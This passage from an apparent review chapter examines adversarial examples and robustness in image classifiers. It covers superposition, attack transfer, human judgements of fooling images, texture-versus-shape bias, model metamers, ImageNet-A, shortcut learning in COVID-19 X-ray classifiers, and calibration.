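Stevinson and colleagues illustrate the role of overlap with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (0.71, −0.71). The best attack for moving an input from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The largest change is to class 3, which is neither the original class nor the target. If class 3 had the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, the attack would not change the evidence for it. Both arrangements have three classes in two dimensions, so the attack can't be determined from the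 number of dimensions without the angles between the class directions.

The researchers then ran a gradient search for attacks and compared its results with the formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random changes scored about 0. In a separate test on the 90-class network, a search that only estimates gradients from trial changes scored 0.79. The gradient search therefore finds the attack given by the formula, but this is weak evidence that overlap *causes* the vulnerability. The network is linear, so $g$ is the gradient of the gap between the two logits, and a gradient search should find it whether or not the class directions overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source.

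Experiments that vary the amount of overlap provide stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table gives the percentage of inputs that networks of two widths still labelled correctly under attack.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
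|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The number of classes is unlikely to explain the whole effect, although it rises with crowding within each row and could by itself make the task more fragile. Across the two rows, a network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions got 87.2% right, while one with only 8 classes in 2 dimensions got 11.1% right.

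### Why attacks transfer in the toy task

The formula may also explain why an attack on one network can fool another. If two networks' class and input directions differ only by a rotation, the dot products between those directions are the same in both networks, so $g$ and the best attack are also the same.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the networks' directions were by changing the correlations in the training data. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks with different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When all the classes were placed in a circle and neighbours tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement of directions, and 98% transferred.

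Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that some images altered to fool one network also fooled the other. Superposition could explain this, because both halves contain the same correlations between strokes, so the networks might arrange their features similarly even though they share no pictures. But real networks also share faint predictive patterns, which could explain the result too, so transfer alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

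### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

To test image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the output of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. The layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions to represent the ten classes. Narrower layers forced the class directions to overlap more. The average overlap, ignoring sign, was 0.61 with 2 dimensions and 0.12 with 10.

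For each successful attack, the researchers estimated how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class's logit. They compared these estimates with the overlap between each class's direction and $w_t - w_s$, leaving out the original and target classes because the attack changes their logits by design. In one example, an attack that changed the network's classification from truck to car also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the logit for "horse", consistent with the overlaps. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to two brightness steps. The table gives the average correlation and the network's accuracy in per cent.

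| Dimensions | Correlation | No attack | Blur, noise and similar | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

The correlation is partly built into the output layer. Each logit is the dot product of its class direction and the same few activations, so a push from "truck" towards "car" has to move the other logits according to how much their directions overlap with those two. With only two dimensions, they can hardly move any other way. The correlation shows that attacks push the activations roughly along $w_t - w_s$, but not that attacks would fail if the class directions didn't overlap.

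Accuracy under attack is a better test, and it hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures rose with ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low, so the vulnerability doesn't arise only because the network is too small. But the same figures fit poorly with their own explanation. Going from 2 dimensions to 10 removed most of the overlap between class directions, yet the attack still made about 85% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 80% before.

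So crowding in the last layer can't be the main reason these transformers are vulnerable. The earlier layers may still have plenty of superposition, which the experiment didn't change. The attack may also have been too strong to reveal a difference, since it succeeded on most pictures at every width. Weaker attacks on the same networks would help show whether it was.

The researchers also trained transformers with no bottleneck and a last layer of 384 dimensions. Increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the activations vary in fewer directions. The number needed to cover 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A network can therefore make its classes overlap even when it has enough dimensions to keep them apart. As in the bottleneck experiment, a high correlation doesn't show that the overlap made the attacks succeed.

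### Whether superposition is the main cause

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and they consider it possible that it is the primary one. They argue that it could explain all the main facts about them. For instance, changes to many unrelated features would look like noise, and adversarial training would lower accuracy because a network with less superposition can store less. If they are right, making networks robust will always reduce their capacity, but it will also make them easier to interpret.

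Stevinson and colleagues make a weaker claim: superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, and it may matter most in networks with little capacity and be secondary elsewhere. The evidence fits this claim better, because experiments on toy networks show that overlap can cause errors, but no experiment has reduced superposition throughout a real image classifier and measured whether it became harder to fool.

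A classifier can also be vulnerable without any superposition. Suppose its only feature is the faint pattern from the earlier example of cat and dog pictures. That feature has no others to overlap with, but an attacker can still switch the label from "cat" to "dog" with tiny changes to the pixels.

### Superposition and patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues' account of which patterns in photographs predict the label is compatible with superposition, which concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Faint patterns give the network more features to store, so the features overlap more and an attacker has more ways to move each readout. Elimadi's toy result fits this explanation, since dropping the weak features also reduced the overlap.

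The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the pattern and on how large a change the attacker may make. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in a network where its direction is perpendicular to the directions that decide the label, and fragile in a network where it overlaps with them.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying the data and the overlap independently. Researchers would add a faint predictive pattern to one of two otherwise identical sets of pictures. They would then train networks on each set, some with perpendicular feature directions and some with overlapping ones, while keeping the stored features and the ordinary accuracy the same. If only the data matters, networks trained with the pattern should be vulnerable even when their directions are perpendicular. If only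 overlap matters, networks with overlapping directions should be vulnerable even without the pattern. If both matter, each should increase vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task already covers part of this design. It has no planted faint pattern, but it did show that networks became vulnerable when their class directions overlapped and not when the directions were perpendicular. The experiment would be much harder to run on photographs, because nobody can yet change the overlap in every layer while keeping the features the same. Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem, because it can change both the features and the overlap.

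The mislabelled-dataset experiment could provide a second test. Researchers would make adversarial examples for a crowded network, label them with the target class, and use them to train a new network whose features are arranged differently. If the alterations contain patterns from real photographs, the new network should learn to recognize real members of the target class. If they work only because of the original network's overlaps, it should learn almost nothing useful, as happened with the examples that Nakkiran designed to fool a single network. The arrangement must differ because networks trained on the same photographs may share overlaps, and an alteration that exploits shared overlaps could be mistaken for a pattern in the data.

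## Comparisons with human observers

An image counts as misclassified because people would label it differently. Researchers who make fooling images and adversarial examples often assume this without testing it. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, relied on their own judgment when they called their images unrecognizable. Other researchers have since asked large groups of people to label such images, and the answers depend on which images people see and which labels they can choose.

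### Guessing the label of a fooling image

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. The first experiment used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images. Each appeared with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

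Other experiments made the choice harder or used different images. In one, the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for an image it had labelled "bagel". Two others offered all 48 labels at once, and one of these asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine's answer. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). The table gives Zhou and Firestone's percentage of participants who did better than chance, next to the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

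| Images and task | Options | Participants above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random alternative | 2 | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterns, AlexNet's second choice | 2 | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Static | 8 | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
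| Photographs with a patch of noise | 2 | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

Counting the participants who agreed with AlexNet more often than chance gives a very different impression from measuring how often each participant agreed. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match AlexNet once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this method. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with AlexNet on as many as half of the images.

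Still, 10% is almost five times the chance rate, so the images contain clues that people can use to identify their labels. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance.

A small group of images accounts for much of this agreement. The "chain-link fence" image looks like a chain-link fence, and the "computer keyboard" image has rows of rectangles. In the guessing version, the most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's label for three-quarters of the images. Dujmović and colleagues counted 21 of the 48 images with agreement at or below chance, while Zhou and Firestone had counted only about ten, so the two groups evidently used different criteria.

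### Harder labels and other images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using broad clues such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. To test this, they took ten of the patterned images and chose three alternative labels for each, all naming objects that shared its visible features. For example, the alternatives for an image with a bright orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another group saw the same images with random alternatives and agreed 49.8% of the time.

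The network had more than 99% confidence in its labels for these images even though all the competing labels were available to it. This contrast with people is a little less striking than it looks, because the search had selected each image for that confidence, which takes only a modest lead in the logits. The researchers also picked the competing labels by eye to fit the image, which makes agreement about as difficult as possible, whereas random labels make it easy. The experiment still shows that the visible clues narrowed the answer only to a group of labels, and that whatever separated "volcano" from "table lamp" for the network was of little use to people.

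The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images for each class. Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which of five looked most and least like the class, then tested other groups on those two images. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, though the network was equally confident in both. Agreement on one "penguin" image therefore doesn't show that people and the network use the same features to recognize penguins.

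People found no usable clues in some kinds of fooling image. With ten labels to choose from, they agreed with the network an average of 26% of the time on images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet. Agreement was close to the chance rate of 10% on images made to fool networks trained on MNIST, and exactly at chance on the MNIST static. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static for ImageNet networks by following the gradient. Participants saw three of these images and were asked to pick the one that matched a label. They did no better than chance overall, and did not score significantly above chance on any single image.

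Zhou and Firestone's participants had done better with static, choosing the right image 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Those images came from the evolutionary search, and Zhou and Firestone noticed that many contained a small object-like patch near the centre. The gradient-made static is therefore a cleaner example of a pattern that is enough for a network to identify an object but means nothing to people.

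A feature can be common to many networks without being one that people use. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images that ten networks labelled with high confidence and almost always in the same way. People again did well at picking the networks' label when the alternatives were random, but did slightly worse than chance when the alternatives were competing labels.

### What "unrecognizable" can mean

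Zhou and Firestone point out that looking like something is different from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Someone who picks "bagel" for a golden blob may only mean that "bagel" is the best label available. A classifier also has to pick the best available label and has no separate output for mere resemblance.

"Unrecognizable" could therefore mean that people wouldn't name the object unprompted, that they wouldn't believe the picture shows it, or that they couldn't pick the picture's label even from a short list. Many of the patterned images are unrecognizable only in the first two senses, while the static generated using gradients is unrecognizable in all three. Neither study asked people to name the images without a list, though Zhou and Firestone doubt that many would have succeeded.

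Whether people can match an image to the network's label affects what we can conclude about what the network has learned. If people can match a pattern to "baseball" because of its red stitching, the network may well use a feature that people also associate with baseballs, although it could be responding to another part of the image. If people can't match the image to its label at all, the network must be using something they don't see or don't connect with the object.

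Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that adversarial changes to images can also affect people, so the claim that people see no relevant change in an adversarial example needs similar care. Dujmović and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds. The alterations reduced the viewers' accuracy by less than 10%, a far smaller effect than such changes have on a network.

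Zhou and Firestone suggest that people miss the tiniest alterations because their eyesight is limited, not because they recognize objects differently. That may be true of changes smaller than a screen can display. But as Dujmović and colleagues point out, networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can see those changes clearly.

### Texture against shape

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that networks learn local parts and textures instead of an object's overall form. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested a related claim using 1,280 images whose shape and texture came from different categories, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

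Participants saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt further visual processing. They then clicked on one of 16 category icons, with no instruction to favour shape or texture. Four networks labelled the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels onto the 16 categories. All four had correctly labelled the original pictures of objects and textures, so a wrong answer couldn't come from failing to recognise the object or the texture on its own.

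The score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that matched the shape and the texture. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16, another convolutional network, 17.2%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's three highest labels were "Indian elephant", "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". Together they took 99.9% of the probability, which left at most 0.1% for every kind of cat.

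One reason may be that a network can do well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these images, the small-patch network had a top-five accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

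Training on the repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture can evidently learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage this.

These results fit Nguyen and colleagues' suspicion, but the experiment compared cues in fully trained networks, so it doesn't show that networks learn textures *before* they learn overall form. "Texture" was also a broad category. For man-made objects, the texture picture often showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A network that labels such a picture "bottle" may be detecting small bottle shapes rather than a surface. The fooling images with rows of buttons have the same ambiguity.

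Shape bias can also mislead, because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. Suppose one network labels 100 images and matches the shape on 10, the texture on 2 and neither on 88. Its shape bias is 83%. Another network matches the shape on 50 and the texture on 40, so its shape bias is only 56%, though it recognized five times as many shapes. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) warns that a model can have a high shape bias while giving nonsense answers to most images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks.

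### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of the conflict experiment favoured its result. Style transfer spread the texture over both the object and the background, which gave networks more of it to detect. The texture also carried colours and pieces of outline from its source. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows examples of shape information leaking into the texture. Participants gave their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

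Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into 9 or 36 square pieces and shuffled them to disrupt overall or local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty participants labelled the pictures by choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

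| Observer | 9 pieces | 36 pieces | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. But their comparison of the two cues isn't quite fair, because the treatments weren't equally strong. By their own measures, a filter with nearly the same settings as the one they used left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces of the image left only about 18% of the shape. A network might well lose more accuracy if the filter removed more of the texture.

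Comparisons between observers are safer because all of them saw the same pictures. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people did when the researchers shuffled 36 pieces, and it also lost more than people with only nine. The nine-piece result counts against the idea that the network ignores overall form, since shuffling should then have had little effect on it. But shuffling also adds sharp edges between the pieces, which could themselves have confused the network.

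The two experiments also measure different things. The conflict experiment measures which cue determines the answer when the cues disagree, and the removal experiment measures how well an observer classifies images when one cue is removed. A network could follow texture whenever the cues conflict and still use shape when the texture is weak.

Newer designs and training methods clearly narrowed the gap. A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's score on the 36-piece pictures from 27.6% to 61.8% without any change to its design. CLIP came very close to people in every column. Some of the improvement may have a simpler explanation than more human-like vision, since modern training often includes damaged pictures that resemble the test. The training data matters too. A ResNet-50 trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and one trained on medical images depended more on colour.

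Like the text-to-image classifiers of Jaini and colleagues, the generative models in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) relied on shape more than older convolutional networks did, though the results varied greatly between objects. In a small test on photographs from 200 classes, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still relied mostly on texture, and that adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape. Training on labels alone therefore commonly produces a strong preference for texture, but not all image classifiers have one. The newest network in Burgert and colleagues' table dates from 2023, so their figures don't cover the large multimodal models of 2025 and 2026.

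### Pictures that are identical to the network

An adversarial example shows that a network responds to something people ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked instead for differences that people notice and the network ignores. The term "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image in a chosen layer of the network.

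Suppose a layer has a single neuron that adds two pixel values. The inputs (0.2, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.1) both give 0.8, so later layers that receive only this sum cannot distinguish them. To make a metamer for a real layer, researchers start from noise and follow the gradient until the layer's activations match those for a photograph.

A metamer has to meet a stricter requirement than a fooling image, which only has to get the intended label. If a metamer's activations in the last hidden layer exactly match the photograph's, its logits and confidence are also the same. A check such as OpenMax, which looks for unusual logits, would therefore treat the two images identically.

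Every classifier has metamers because it has to discard information. ResNet-18 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 activations before its output layer, and it should ignore many differences between images, such as a slight shift in a dog's position. If it ignored only differences that don't matter to people either, the metamers of a dog image would still look like dogs. But Feather and colleagues found that people often couldn't recognize metamers made from the late layers of standard networks, so those layers had discarded differences that people need to recognize the object.

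Ilyas and colleagues built training pictures by matching an ordinary network's activations. These pictures support the same conclusion, because the network encoded two pictures almost identically even though people would see different objects in them.

An unrecognizable metamer shows that the layer responds almost identically to the clean photograph and to an image that people can't recognize, which is a large departure from human vision. It doesn't show that the network ignores form altogether. The search starts from noise, and nothing in it removes noise that the layer doesn't respond to, so the image could contain a faint outline that the network can detect but that people can't make out through the static.

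### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Adversarial training might bring a network's categories closer to people's, because it discourages the use of faint patterns. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "controversial stimuli", images designed to make two classifiers disagree. If one classifier labels an image "lion" and the other labels it "garbage truck", people's responses can show which classifier is closer to human judgement.

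In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues searched for such images pixel by pixel. People's answers tended to match the classifications of an adversarially trained network rather than those of an ordinary one. But when both networks were robust, the images were often as unrecognizable as fooling images, so people's answers were hard to interpret. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among the outputs of BigGAN, which generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs.

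They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers called ViT-B and Swin-L. For a pair of classifiers $f$ and $g$ with target labels $A$ and $B$, an evolutionary search adjusted the generator's input to minimize

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the generated picture. This quantity approaches zero only when $f$ is nearly certain of $A$ and $g$ is nearly certain of $B$. The generator received a mixture of the same two classes, so the pictures were often blends, such as something between a frog and a race car.

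The researchers used six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of labels drawn from eight classes. They ran the search at least eight times for each combination and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, which gave 1,008 images. For the examples printed in the paper, the classifiers gave their target labels an average probability of 0.99, counting only the two labels in question.

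Sixty participants each judged 168 images, and every image received ten judgements. For each image, participants chose between the two target labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often various predictions matched an individual participant's choice, where random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Prediction | Match (%) |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made to target it | 48.6 to 51.3 |
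| Majority of the other nine participants, on the same images | 85.0 to 86.8 |
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made for other pairs | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7 to 73.2 (average 67.3) |
| One other participant, on all images | 81.3 |

Participants largely agreed about what the pictures showed, but no targeted classifier predicted their choices better than a coin toss. This held even for images that all ten participants labelled the same way and for answers they said they were certain about.

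The experiment's design partly determines the targeted classifiers' scores. The two classifiers targeted by each image give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. Since each classifier was a target equally often, the four scores must average about 50%, however good or bad the classifiers are. One classifier could still score much higher than the others. In a simulation where one classifier's preferences determined the human answers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. The scores near 50% don't measure how far these classifiers are from people, because four excellent models of human vision could also split their few disagreements evenly.

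The 17 further classifiers give a better measure, because the researchers didn't use them to make or select the images. Their average of 67.3% is best compared with the 81.3% agreement between two individual participants. The majority of nine people is a harder standard, since it averages out individual mistakes. If everyone independently gives the more common answer 90% of the time, two people agree only 82% of the time, but always predicting the common answer would match one person's answer 90% of the time. The 17 classifiers' average was a little over half as far above the 50% expected by chance as the agreement between two people.

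The researchers searched for images on which robust classifiers disagree and kept the most extreme ones, so these figures don't measure everyday error rates. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the four targeted classifiers choose the correct label from 1,000 options for 71.0% to 79.7% of images.

The four classifiers did better on images made for other pairs than on images made to target them, so part of each classifier's disagreement with people was specific to that classifier. Reznik and colleagues compare this with the metamer experiments, where people's recognition of one network's metamers correlated closely with other networks' recognition of them. In both cases, a search that targets one network finds peculiarities that other networks don't fully share.

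Among the 17 classifiers, neither accuracy under attack nor size was significantly related to agreement with people, though 17 is a small sample for detecting such a relationship. Reznik and colleagues attribute this to the limited scope of adversarial training. The four classifiers trained this way had learned to keep the correct label when each pixel value changes by up to 4/255. A picture halfway between a lion and a garbage truck differs from any training photograph by much more than that, so adversarial training does not directly determine its label. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another on only 67.2% of such pictures, about as often as they agreed with people.

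## Confident errors on ordinary photographs and in systems in use

Classifiers also mislabel real, unaltered photographs, sometimes with high confidence. These errors matter most to people who use classifiers, because few of the images a system in use receives were made or chosen to fool it.

### Photographs that a network got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers but fairly easy for people. The dataset, ImageNet-A, covers 200 ImageNet classes that are different enough for a mix-up to be a serious mistake, such as labelling a Persian cat "candle". The researchers downloaded photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and filtered them in four steps:

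1. Run ten crops of each photograph through two versions of ResNet-50, and discard the photograph if any crop gets the correct label.
2. Discard it as well if either network gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs for each type of confusion, such as Persian cats labelled "lynx".
4. Choose clear photographs by hand that show only one of the classes.

They began with 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The first two steps left 8,925 and the third left 1,452, from which they chose 80.

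Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs in these classes correctly. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right, and the best network in the study, a vision transformer, got 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, based on results from the graduate students who built the dataset.

These scores come from heavily filtered photographs, so they don't imply that classifiers fail on 98% of photographs in general. The first two steps removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, and the final 80 were about one in a thousand of those downloaded. The two networks used as filters would score close to zero on ImageNet-A by design, so the failures of networks that played no part in the selection are more informative. If those networks' mistakes had been independent of ResNet-50's, they would still have labelled about 90%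 of these photographs correctly. The networks must therefore share weaknesses, though some of the photographs may be hard for any observer. The filter also probably lowers the scores of networks similar to ResNet-50 the most, which makes it harder to compare designs.

The filter limited only confidence in the correct class, so ImageNet-A contains low-confidence errors as well as confident ones. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers noticed that networks often associated background objects with a class, such as feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. They judged this mostly by eye. In one case they changed only the colours of a photograph that a network had confidently labelled "banana", and the network then labelled it correctly.

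Later networks do much better. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives ImageNet-A scores of 69.3% to 87.3% for five image encoders that choose among written labels, as CLIP does. The best score is close to the human estimate. But the photographs were selected because ResNet-50, a design from 2015, misclassified them, and selecting photographs the same way with one of the newer encoders would probably turn up new failures.

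An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, slightly below the ordinary one. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that a version of CLIP trained to resist small alterations did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests on naturally difficult pictures.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays relied on several shortcuts.

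The problem arose because many published classifiers had been trained on positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement, taking positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from a collection of 112,120 at a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted the label.

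The classifiers did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

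To find the shortcuts, the researchers first made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges. The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed side markers and altered the borders.

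DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays directly to measure how much a particular marker affects the prediction. Saliency maps and generative networks don't establish this, because the first show where a classifier's output is sensitive and the second show how two sets of images differ. Swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. An increase of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million and could take a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another X-ray, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from single examples, but in each test at most 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

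Even the performance that remained at the new hospitals may have depended partly on shortcuts. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a classifier could use position in either one. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. The drop in performance and the shared shortcuts make that inference reasonable, but they didn't measure the proportion directly.

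*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) identified contrast and sharpness as further shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Both depend on the equipment and its settings, and they can't be cropped out the way a letter in the corner can.

It is unclear whether any of these classifiers affected patients. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but not whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

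### Calibration

A hospital could cope better with a classifier's mistakes if the classifier were less confident when it was likely to be wrong. Researchers usually check confidence by measuring calibration. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 90 of them should be right. A classifier is overconfident if only 70 are right and underconfident if 98 are.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

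$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. Suppose half of the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 84% of them are right, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 64% are right. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.04, so the calibration error is 0.05.

A classifier that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident on unfamiliar images. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 950 on familiar images and 50 on unfamiliar ones. If it gets 870 of the familiar images and 30 of the unfamiliar ones right, it is perfectly calibrated overall, because 900 of its 1,000 answers are correct. But it is right on only 60% of the unfamiliar images, so its 90% confidence would be far too high at a new site where every image is unfamiliar.

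In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that networks of the time, such as ResNet, were systematically overconfident. They also popularized a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T).$$

An operator chooses the temperature $T$ that best fits a set of labelled pictures. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 for dog, wolf and sofa, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence in "dog" from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the label.

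Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer network designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer network designs and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that unfamiliar pictures raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets the newer networks' initial underconfidence. The improvement is useful, but it comes from two errors that partly cancel, so it doesn't show that the networks can recognize unfamiliar pictures. The pattern didn't hold for four sets of medical images,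 where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers whether they were new or old.

### CLIP and models that answer in words

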